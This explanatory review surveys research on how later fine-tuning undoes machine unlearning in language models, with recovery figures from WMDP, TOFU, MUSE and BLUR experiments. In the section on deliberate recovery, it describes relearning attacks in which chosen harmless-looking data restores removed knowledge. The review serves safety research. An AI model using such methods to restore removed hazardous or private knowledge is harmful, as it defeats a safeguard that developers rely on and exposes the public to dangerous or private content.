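# How later fine-tuning can undo machine unlearning in deployed models

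## What unlearning does, and where later training enters

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models use it on private records, copyrighted text and hazardous technical knowledge. The removal often doesn't last. Reversal is the return of removed knowledge, intended or not, after benign fine-tuning, meaning further training for an ordinary purpose on data that does not contain the removed content.

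Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a four-option test of that biology fell from 64% to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on the biology test rose to 59%, averaged over three points in that training. A copy of the original model that had never been unlearned scored 63% after the same fine-tuning. Another copy, unlearned by a different method, continued a passage about herpes with strings of symbols before fine-tuning and with fluent text about how the virus lies dormant in nerve tissue afterward.

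Wang and colleagues measure removal by forget quality, which is one minus accuracy on questions about the removed knowledge, so a higher score means better removal. In their mathematics case, forget quality fell from 0.68 to 0.41.

### Why developers unlearn, and what counts as success

Deletion requests are the oldest reason for unlearning. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) notes that data protection law in the EU, the US and China now contains some form of a right to be forgotten. But deleting a person's record from a database does not remove what a model memorised from it during training, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes. Copyright raises a similar problem, since models can reproduce passages of books they were trained on. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites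 lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta among the pressures on developers.

A newer motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) can extract it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed in *The WMDP Benchmark* that companies use unlearning to remove the knowledge before they deploy a model, so that even a successful jailbreak would not expose it.

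Each of these jobs starts with a forget set, which contains either the data to be removed or examples of the knowledge to be removed. The developer usually also has a retain set, which is data on which the model's behaviour should not change. The forget set can be an exact list of records for a deletion request, but it is only a sample when the target is hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues, for example, used biology papers from the PubMed database as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set, and hoped that the effect would spread to the rest of the subject.

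The standard for judging removal is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. It shows what a model would do if it had never seen the data, including what it would get right by luck or inference. Unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining a large model, so retrained references exist mostly in research, for models small enough to train twice.

### How three common methods change the weights

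Most unlearning methods for language models are a form of fine-tuning with an unusual objective. The unlearning update is the difference between the unlearned model's weights and the original model's weights.

Gradient ascent is the simplest of these methods. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and ordinary training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction on the forget set, which is meant to roughly undo the original learning. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss can grow without limit and the push on a passage doesn't weaken once the model has stopped predicting it. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran the method on its own in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general usefulness soon fell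 to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a remedy. It keeps the direction of gradient ascent but shrinks each example's step as the model forgets that example. For an answer in the forget set, let r be the probability that the current model gives it divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss multiplies each example's gradient-ascent step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That multiplier equals 1 at the start, when r is 1, and approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable, so forgotten examples have little further effect on the weights. With β set to 1, it is about 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. Zhang and colleagues prove,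 in a simplified setting, that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU; Li and colleagues) trains on a model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long vector of numbers, the representation, to the next. RMU fixes one layer and one random direction. One penalty trains the weights to bring that layer's representation of forget-set text close to a scaled copy of the random vector, while a second keeps its representation of retain-set text close to the original model's. The layers above then receive noise whenever the removed subject comes up. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lowers the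 model's confidence in its tokens and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Because RMU computes both penalties at the chosen layer, it does not update the weights above that layer.

These methods fit one template, which Wang and colleagues write as a single quantity to minimise:

total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set in the intended way, and the retain loss is low when the model's behaviour on the retain set has not changed. The constant γ, which is zero or larger, sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Gradient ascent on its own corresponds to γ = 0.

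Both losses depend only on the model's present weights, and don't account for how those weights will change when someone later trains the model on mathematics. An optimiser can therefore do very well on both losses even when many nearby settings of the weights would let the model answer the removed questions. The later training has its own loss, which doesn't include the forget set, so nothing in it penalises the return of the removed knowledge. Wang and colleagues observe that most existing methods treat unlearning as a standalone step, although it is rarely the last step in industrial pipelines.

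Researchers disagree about whether unlearning hides knowledge or alters it more deeply. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the knowledge is hidden. Li and colleagues inferred a deeper change for an early form of RMU, because simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations did only slightly better than chance. In either case, later fine-tuning can undo the unlearning.

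### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on reversal, and a score on one of them does not translate into a score on another.

| Benchmark | Material to be removed | Form of the test | Result expected without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options | 25% accuracy |
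| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 fictitious authors | Questions with written answers, 20 per author | Whatever the retrained reference scores |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | Reproduction of the text, and factual questions about it | Whatever the retrained reference scores |

The questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) test for dangerous knowledge indirectly. Li and colleagues had specialists write them about knowledge that borders on the dangerous material or leads up to it, because publishing the material itself would have helped attackers. Each question has four options, and the letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer. Guessing earns 25%, so the sensible target for forget quality on WMDP is 0.75, not 1. Accuracy well below 25% would be suspicious, because a model can only avoid right answers systematically if it still has some information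 about which ones they are.

TOFU uses invented authors, so there is no question of what a model learned about them elsewhere. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then ask an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The model learns the biographies only through that fine-tuning, so producing a retrained reference takes only one more short run on the remaining authors. Written answers have no fixed chance level. In papers that use TOFU, forget quality usually means how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained reference on the forget set, rather than one minus accuracy.

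MUSE has one version for news and another for books. Wang and colleagues report two of its scores, VerbMem for memorised wording and KnowMem for memorised facts. For both, a lower score on forget-set material is better. Before unlearning, their models had memorised the wording of the books much more than that of the news articles, with VerbMem scores of 99.8 and 58.4 respectively.

### Three places where the weights change again

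Later training can be full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds about 66,000, less than half a percent as many. LoRA therefore takes fewer computing resources, and a provider can store one base model with a separate adapter for each customer. LoRA can still undo unlearning, as Hu and colleagues showed when they used it to recover removed keywords from models unlearned on TOFU and Harry Potter text.

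Suppose a developer has unlearned hazardous biology from a model, tested that checkpoint (one fixed, identifiable version of the weights), and recorded a good score. The weights may change again in three places, which differ mainly in who can notice the change.

The first source of later training is the developer. After unlearning, the model may still need training to follow instructions, match users' preferences or handle a new domain, and each update after release can add another round. The developer controls the data, the training run and the resulting weights. It can test each new checkpoint against the old score and hold back any that fails, provided someone on the team responsible for the later stage knows about the unlearning.

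Hosted fine-tuning splits that control between the customer, who supplies the training data, and the provider, who trains the model and keeps the weights. The customer decides what the model learns but normally has no reason to test it for bioweapons knowledge or a stranger's deleted records. The provider can run those tests, refuse to serve the resulting model, or apply re-unlearning, which removes the same knowledge again after fine-tuning. When a cloud provider hosts another company's open model, however, its staff may know about the unlearning only from the documentation.

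Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them, train them further on any data using their own computers, and share the results. The developer cannot recall the copies or test checkpoints it never sees, so it must take any measures against the reversal of unlearning before release.

### Accidental reversal and deliberate recovery

Many papers call the reversal of unlearning "benign relearning", a term from Hu and colleagues, who used it more narrowly for an attack. The adversary has access to an unlearned model, through either downloaded weights or a fine-tuning service, and chooses training data to recover the removed content. The data is "benign" in that it is harmless by itself and contains too little information to answer the test questions. In one experiment, they removed Harry Potter material from a model and then fine-tuned it on passages from the same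 material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it.

Later authors widened the term to cases without an attacker. Yoon and colleagues define it in terms of inadvertent recovery of unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of failure, treats it as a weakness of the unlearning methods themselves when ordinary downstream changes accidentally undo their effects. The mathematics case fits this wider meaning, since nobody chose GSM8K to recover knowledge about viruses.

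The two situations need different evidence. An attacker searches for the data and number of training steps that work best, so attack experiments indicate what a determined person can recover. They are weaker evidence of how often a customer training a support assistant will recover the same material by mistake. Estimating that requires experiments with ordinary datasets and stopping rules. A safeguard may also pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, checking the model from every hosted job before serving it will catch many accidents, but it won't stop someone who has their own copy of the weights.

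Neither term covers fine-tuning on data that contains the removed facts. The model learns the facts from that data, as the retrained reference would.

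## How much returns after ordinary fine-tuning

The mathematics case comes from a larger set of measurements. Wang and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta with RMU and, separately, with NPO, then fine-tuned copies of each unlearned model on six tasks unrelated to that knowledge. The tasks were solving mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorting news articles by topic (AGNews), judging whether film reviews were favourable (SST-2), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and picking out pairs of questions that mean the same thing (QQP). As a control, they gave the original model the same training.

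Each run continued until accuracy on the task had changed by less than 1% over three consecutive epochs (passes through the training data). The stopping point depended only on the task, as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. The scores below are forget quality on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would give 0.75.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | GSM8K | AGNews | SST-2 | WinoGrande | MNLI | QQP | Average after |
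|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The RMU model's score fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.42, and the NPO model's from 0.52 to 0.47. The original model's score barely changed, so the six tasks added no knowledge of biology that the test could detect. Any knowledge the unlearned models regained must therefore have come mostly from what remained in their weights.

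Someone running these jobs would have seen no warning in the task results. The RMU model averaged 82.4% accuracy across the six tasks, compared with 82.5% for the original model.

The averages probably understate how much forget quality was lost by the end of training. Each "after" score is the mean of three readings, taken a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and at the end. Forget quality in the RMU model kept falling as training went on, so the early readings raise the mean. For example, invented readings of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.37 would average 0.42, even though the last equals the original model's score. An average of 0.42 is therefore compatible with complete reversal by the end of training.

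### The share of removal undone

The size of the fall is a poor way to compare methods, because NPO had removed much less than RMU to begin with. A fairer measure divides the fall by the amount of removal that there was to lose:

share of removal undone = (Q_before − Q_after) / (Q_before − Q_original)

Q_before and Q_after are the unlearned model's forget quality before and after fine-tuning. Q_original is the original model's forget quality after the same fine-tuning. A share of 0% means that fine-tuning restored none of the lost performance on the removed subject, and 100% means that the model does as well on it as if the unlearning had never happened.

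Wang and colleagues also tested NPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, with the same six tasks. That gives three cases:

| Model and method | Q_before | Q_after | Q_original | Share undone (arithmetic) | Removal left (Q_after − Q_original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta, RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.31 ≈ 84% | 0.05 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta, NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 33% | 0.10 |
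| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27% | 0.32 |

The figures in the last two columns are calculated from the published averages; Wang and colleagues do not report them. Because those averages each cover three points, the shares at the end of training were probably higher.

The figure for NPO on Zephyr is the least precise of the three. Its inputs have only two decimal places, so rounding alone would allow any share from about 27% to 40%. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions. A fall of 5 points is probably more than noise, but it is too small to give a precise ratio.

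The share should also be read alongside the amount of removal that remains. On Zephyr, RMU scored better than NPO before fine-tuning but worse afterward. A developer who compared the two methods only before fine-tuning would have picked RMU and ended up with half as much removal after fine-tuning as with NPO.

### Fine-tuning on general web text

In an earlier paper, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) measured the end point directly for RMU and LLMU, an early method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set. They fine-tuned the unlearned models for 1,000 steps (about 20 minutes on one GPU) on OpenWebText, a collection of text from ordinary web pages. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, so here a higher number means more of the knowledge is available.

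| Model and method | Biology: original | Unlearned | After web text | Cybersecurity: original | Unlearned | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% | 42.0% | 14.3% | 41.8% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% | 46.6% | 1.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |

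Every model returned to within one percentage point of its original score or exceeded it. In most tests, 100 fine-tuning steps were enough. Recovery was least complete in a separate test that used Wikipedia articles to unlearn biology as a whole, where the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU returned to 59.9%, compared with 64.6% originally.

The unlearned scores overstate the effect of unlearning. They are far below the 25% expected from guessing because these models had to write out an answer, and a reply without one counted as wrong. When the Zephyr RMU model did answer a biology question, it was right 39% of the time. Some of the recovery therefore came from the model starting to answer again. Web text is also a less clean test than mathematics problems, since any general collection will contain some biology. But a model probably could not learn enough biology from scattered web pages in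 100 training steps to explain a return to the original score.

After fine-tuning, the Zephyr RMU model was 0.6 points short of the original here and about 5 points short in Wang and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues averaged over three points, which may explain part of the difference, although the training data and scoring also differed. Doshi and Stickland infer that unlearning teaches the model a filter that blocks its answers but leaves the information in place.

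### Memorised text

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model has regained the wording of a text, which is what matters for copyright. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on MUSE, with a Llama-2-7B model that had memorised BBC articles and an ICLM-7B model that had memorised the Harry Potter books. They applied NPO unlearning to each model, then fine-tuned it on the same six tasks. A higher score on VerbMem (wording) or KnowMem (facts) means that more of the material remains, unlike a higher score for forget quality.

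| Stage | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.40 | 63.90 | 99.80 | 59.40 |
| After NPO | 2.53 | 40.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| then GSM8K | 35.38 | 52.73 | 9.69 | 38.03 |
| then AGNews | 13.96 | 53.87 | 1.39 | 36.35 |
| then SST-2 | 3.63 | 44.12 | 1.61 | 31.88 |
| then WinoGrande | 57.27 | 64.96 | 2.86 | 38.00 |
| then MNLI | 32.54 | 48.61 | 8.58 | 33.42 |
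| then QQP | 33.46 | 54.21 | 9.57 | 31.58 |

Training on WinoGrande raised the news model's VerbMem score from 2.53 to 57.27, close to its 58.40 before unlearning. That undoes about 98% of the removal, measured against the original model's score before unlearning because there is no MUSE score for that model after the same fine-tuning. Training on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, undid only about 2%. An average over the six tasks would hide this range, and a developer who tested with SST-2 alone would have concluded that the removal was sound.

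In the books model, by contrast, VerbMem never rose above 9.69, compared with 99.80 originally, but KnowMem recovered to between 53% and 64% of its original level. A rights holder who checked only for copied passages would have found few, even though more than half of the factual knowledge had come back.

The news results also hint that NPO suppressed the model's knowledge of news broadly and that later training lifted the suppression from all of it, though six runs on one model aren't enough to establish this. NPO had damaged the model's knowledge of articles it was supposed to keep, lowering KnowMem on the retain set from 55.20 to 36.25. Training on WinoGrande brought that score back to 54.36, while training on SST-2 brought it only to 38.83. Ranking the six tasks by how much retained knowledge they repaired gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much deleted wording they restored,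 with only MNLI and QQP changing places.

### A control that never saw the data

The language experiments compare an unlearned model with the original, but not with a reference model retrained without the target data. As Yoon and colleagues frame the problem, benign fine-tuning should not lead a retrained model to recover the target. If it did, the recovery would be due to ordinary learning or inference rather than a fault in the unlearning method.

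In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They applied several unlearning methods, then fine-tuned the resulting models on only the retain set, which excludes those 500 pictures.

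For several unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the retained pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from around 50% to nearly 100%. The reference model, retrained without the forgotten pictures, started at about 50% and stayed there after the same fine-tuning. The retained pictures were therefore not enough to teach a model to classify the forgotten ones, and the unlearned models improved only because their weights still held traces of the forgotten pictures.

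The researchers picked atypical pictures, which a classifier seldom gets right unless it trained on them. With typical or randomly chosen pictures, the retrained reference was nearly perfect from the start, because any model that has learned to recognise aeroplanes will recognise an ordinary one. A high score on such pictures after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether unlearning worked. The same ambiguity exists for language models, because a model may infer a removed fact from facts it retained, though it can hardly do this for an obscure fact.

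Some methods did better than others. One method continues training on the retained pictures while steadily shrinking the weights. After 100 epochs, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was about 42%, and later fine-tuning on the retained pictures raised it to 66%, well short of full recovery. After 10 epochs, the model had forgotten little, with accuracy still at 94.5%, and the same fine-tuning raised it to 99.3%.

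The main result held with a larger network, with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and, less sharply, with the higher-resolution photographs of Imagenette. On Imagenette, the SCRUB method had removed little, leaving accuracy on the forget set at 86%, and fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 93%. The retrained reference fell from 68% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, Siddiqui and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on unseen test pictures. This also restored accuracy on the forget set, though somewhat less than fine-tuning on the retain set did. Data from the original training run may therefore restore more of that accuracy than new data of the same kind.

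### Why methods and models differ so much

Part of the gap between RMU at 84% and NPO at 33% on Zephyr comes from how much each method had removed. The NPO model still answered 48% of the biology questions correctly before fine-tuning, so it had kept more than half of its accuracy above chance. Wang and colleagues chose the version of NPO that best preserved Zephyr's general performance, which would favour a light removal. The amount removed can't explain the whole gap, though, because on Llama-3-8B NPO pushed accuracy down to 27%, close to guessing, and only about a quarter of that removal came undone. This deeper removal also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 62.4 to 56.8.

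Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought back a smaller share of the knowledge in the NPO model, but that doesn't show that NPO had erased it. When Wang and colleagues trained the Zephyr models for one epoch on 60 passages from the forget set, forget quality fell to the original model's level, at 0.37 for NPO and 0.36 for RMU. Sixty passages are unlikely to teach everything the test covers, so both models probably still had much of the knowledge.

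A lower share may also mean that a model has become worse at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) warn that distinguishing this from resistance to relearning requires measuring how well the model learns new tasks. This explanation is possible for Zephyr, whose NPO model averaged 80.3% on the six tasks, about two points below the original. It doesn't fit Llama's results, because after training, the Llama NPO model was at least as accurate as the original on the five tasks other than mathematics.

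Three accounts attribute the recovery to the model's weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the classifiers that recovered most easily were the ones whose weights had moved least from the original. They also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions to test models along the straight line between the two. Performance never collapsed along the line to the SCRUB model, whose unlearning reversed almost completely, but it did collapse between the original and the retrained reference. On this account, a fragile method leaves the model close to its old state, with no drop in performance in between to stop later training from returning it there.

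The second possible explanation is the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the unlearning update for NPO with the change that fine-tuning makes to the original model's weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for changes in opposite directions. The result was −0.92, so ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction to unlearning. Fine-tuning the NPO model itself produced a change with a similarity of −0.41 to the unlearning update, so it partly reversed that update. The −0.92 is surprisingly strong, because two unrelated changes to billions of weights would normally have a similarity close to 0. It also comes from one method on one benchmark, so it can't explain why RMU did worse than NPO.

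*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) offers the third account, in which an unlearning edit's survival depends on which weights it changes. In a simple layer, the training signal for each weight is multiplied by the activity of the input that feeds it. If an input is active for the removed subject but inactive on the later training data, its weights receive no signal, so an unlearning edit to them survives. Methods such as RMU and NPO instead spread small changes over many weights, including ones that ordinary data uses, so training on ordinary data can reverse them.

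Their measurements count against distance as a general explanation. On TOFU, using the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far (0.75 and 0.77 on the same scale). Yet after training on the retain set, a score for how much of the removed answers the model could reproduce rose by 0.089 for NPO and by 0.307 for RMU. In a harsher test, where the later training included some forgotten data, a score based on location predicted the amount of relearning across 30 unlearned models considerably better than distance did, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.36. The location score separates methods that edit selected weights from methods that spread their changes, but it barely ranks the latter among themselves, so it doesn't explain the difference between RMU and NPO.

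One plausible reason for that difference is the design of RMU. Because it leaves the weights above its chosen layer untouched, later training may only need to clean up the signal that reaches them. This remains a guess, and RMU isn't always the weaker method. The same TOFU experiments produced a different order when the model was larger:

| Method | 1B: unlearned | After retain-set training | Rise | 3B: unlearned | After retain-set training | Rise |
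|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | −0.001 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.211 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.026 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.307 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.068 |

Lower scores mean better removal. Of the three methods, RMU was the most fragile on the 1-billion-parameter model, and gradient ascent was the most fragile on the 3-billion-parameter model. The retrained reference's scores hardly changed at either size. This reference provides a control for language models that the WMDP experiments lack, although the retain set here consisted of similar questions about other invented authors.

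Results also depend on which checkpoint is tested. Doshi and Stickland found that results for RMU and LLMU differed significantly between checkpoints even with identical settings, and they needed roughly ten runs for each combination of model, method and dataset to find an acceptable checkpoint. The share of knowledge that returns in one checkpoint therefore describes that checkpoint much better than it describes the method in general.

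### Larger models and newer methods

The largest language model in these measurements is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues used RMU to unlearn its cybersecurity knowledge, which lowered its accuracy on the WMDP questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Training on retained data then raised it to 55.2%. Measured against the original model, which scored 58.1% after the same training, the unlearned model regained about 72% of the lost accuracy (7.3 of 10.2 points). However, RMU had removed only a third of the accuracy above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a thorough removal would hold up at this size.

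Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem. McKinney and colleagues based their method on a more exact estimate of how each weight change affects retained behaviour. Before fine-tuning, it matched RMU on Zephyr, with 30.1% accuracy on the biology questions against RMU's 30.4%, and it disturbed the model's other output less. Fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the removal. Li, Tao and colleagues, working with Llama and Qwen models, report a defence that reduces relearning from benign data by 9.9 points on average, so the standard methods they started from were still losing at least that much.

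These results don't establish how much unlearned knowledge would return in the much larger models that companies now deploy. Even within the small range tested, size had no consistent effect. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters made NPO and RMU more durable on TOFU but gradient ascent slightly less so. Doshi and Stickland knew of no deployed system that used RMU or LLMU when they wrote in 2024, and the experiments since then have involved fine-tuning open research models on one dataset at a time, whereas a commercial model may go through several kinds of training in succession.

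WMDP questions test for dangerous knowledge only indirectly, so a model that recovers 84% of the score it lost has not necessarily regained 84% of a dangerous ability. It may be able to recognise a correct answer without being able to work through a procedure. Two measures of the same removed material can also diverge widely after the same training, as they did for the Harry Potter model.

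## Which fine-tuning jobs carry the most risk

The MUSE news model kept almost all of its unlearning after training on film reviews but lost nearly all of it after training on pronoun puzzles. The obvious way to predict the outcome of a fine-tuning job is to check whether the new data is about the removed subject.

### Topic

The BLUR benchmark (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) has three tiers of fine-tuning text for each body of removed knowledge, ranging from closely related to unrelated. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the closest tier was passages about the character, the middle tier was text about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant tier was 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a mock Latin filler. The middle tier was general college biology for WMDP and text about car brands for RWKU, a benchmark in which a model unlearns facts about 200 famous people. BLUR leaves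 out TOFU because it is hard to say which topics are related to an invented author.

The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the tested model's answer. They run from 0 to 1, and even unrelated answers usually score above 0 because they contain the same common words. SCRUB trains a model to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set.

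| Removed knowledge | Method | Unlearned | After closest tier | After middle tier | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
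| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

In eight of the nine rows, text on topics closer to the unlearned material restored more of it, and Hu, Kale and colleagues concluded that relevance affects how much comes back. The size of the effect varies a lot. With gradient ascent, text about Harry Potter raised the score by 0.20 and text about magic by only 0.06. On RWKU, text about car brands restored nearly as much about famous people (0.09) as text about films and celebrities did (0.10). Hu, Kale and colleagues also write that fine-tuning improved the score in every case, but the filler lowered all three RWKU scores.

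Some of the Harry Potter gain may be ordinary learning. Hu, Kale and colleagues intended the closest tier to contain no answers, but its text gives Harry's date of birth, and one test question asks for his birthday.

Yoon and colleagues found two further problems with the comparison. The tiers differ in size, and BLUR trains for one epoch on each, so a larger tier gives the model more weight updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single reading at the end can miss a peak. In the WMDP test with NPO, the closest and middle tiers gave the model the same number of updates, but the middle tier produced more recovery than the closest after two updates and less by the end of the epoch.

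The tests were rerun with the same number of updates for every tier (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU), using the highest score reached after any update. Most of the closest tier's advantage then disappeared. In many cases the middle tier restored nearly as much as the closest tier, and on Harry Potter even the Lorem ipsum did.

The highest score reflects a job's worst point, which may come before the end. That suits a risk assessment because a developer may stop early or keep an intermediate checkpoint. But the maximum of up to 30 fluctuating scores also picks up noise, and a higher ROUGE-L score doesn't prove that facts returned. If unlearning had left a model incoherent, its score could rise just because it was writing normal sentences again. The rerun is therefore good evidence that a distant topic doesn't make a job safe, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge filler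 text restores.

### Sentence form

Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They measure form with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer string)

"Where was Ann born?" and "Where was Raj born?" both have 19 characters, counting spaces. Changing "Ann" to "Raj" takes three substitutions, so the similarity is 1 − 3/19, or about 0.84. "Is Ann a poet?" concerns the same person as the first question but has a different form. Turning "Where was" into "Is" takes 8 edits and turning "born" into "a poet" takes 5, so its similarity to the first question is 1 − 13/19, or about 0.32.

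The similarity between two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences, which is usually much lower. Even Lorem ipsum scores 0.18 to 0.19 against the removed material in BLUR, so a value near 0.2 is weak evidence of similarity. BLUR's closest tiers score only 0.19 to 0.22. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of the apparent effect of topic to these differences in form, but the differences are too small to support that argument by themselves.

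Their main experiment separates topic from form more cleanly. They took a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU and made it unlearn 10 of the 200 invented authors. The test asks for the full name of a forgotten author, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth, and an answer counts only if it contains the exact name. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on one of two sets:

- **Same form:** questions that ask for the full names of other authors, whom the model had not unlearned. Their similarity to the test questions is 0.45.
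- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or which awards they won. Their similarity to the test questions is 0.23.

One set of runs gave these shares of names recovered:

| Fine-tuning data | 11 updates | 23 updates | 35 updates | 47 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same form, other authors | 20% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Same authors, other questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

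The rates move in steps of ten percentage points, so the test probably covers about ten names, and the drop from 80% to 70% would be a single name. The zeros are surprising because the same-topic questions contain the forgotten names, and one question links a name to the birthplace mentioned in the test. The same-topic questions also come from the forget set, so this data is not strictly benign. The retrained reference recovered no names from either set, so the same-form questions did not reveal the answers.

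Fine-tuning on the same-form set restored more names than fine-tuning on the same-topic set under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic set restored no names, while a few updates on the same-form set brought names back. NPO showed the same pattern. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest, but same-form training could restore them completely.

Fine-tuning on questions with the same form as the forgotten ones probably restores the answers because unlearning mostly suppressed their stock wording rather than the facts. A typical TOFU answer begins with stock wording, such as "The full name of the author is", and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning lowered the probability of the stock wording faster than that of the name. When they supplied the stock wording, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.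 Once fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the stock wording again, the name follows. One possible defence is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that no single wording dominates.

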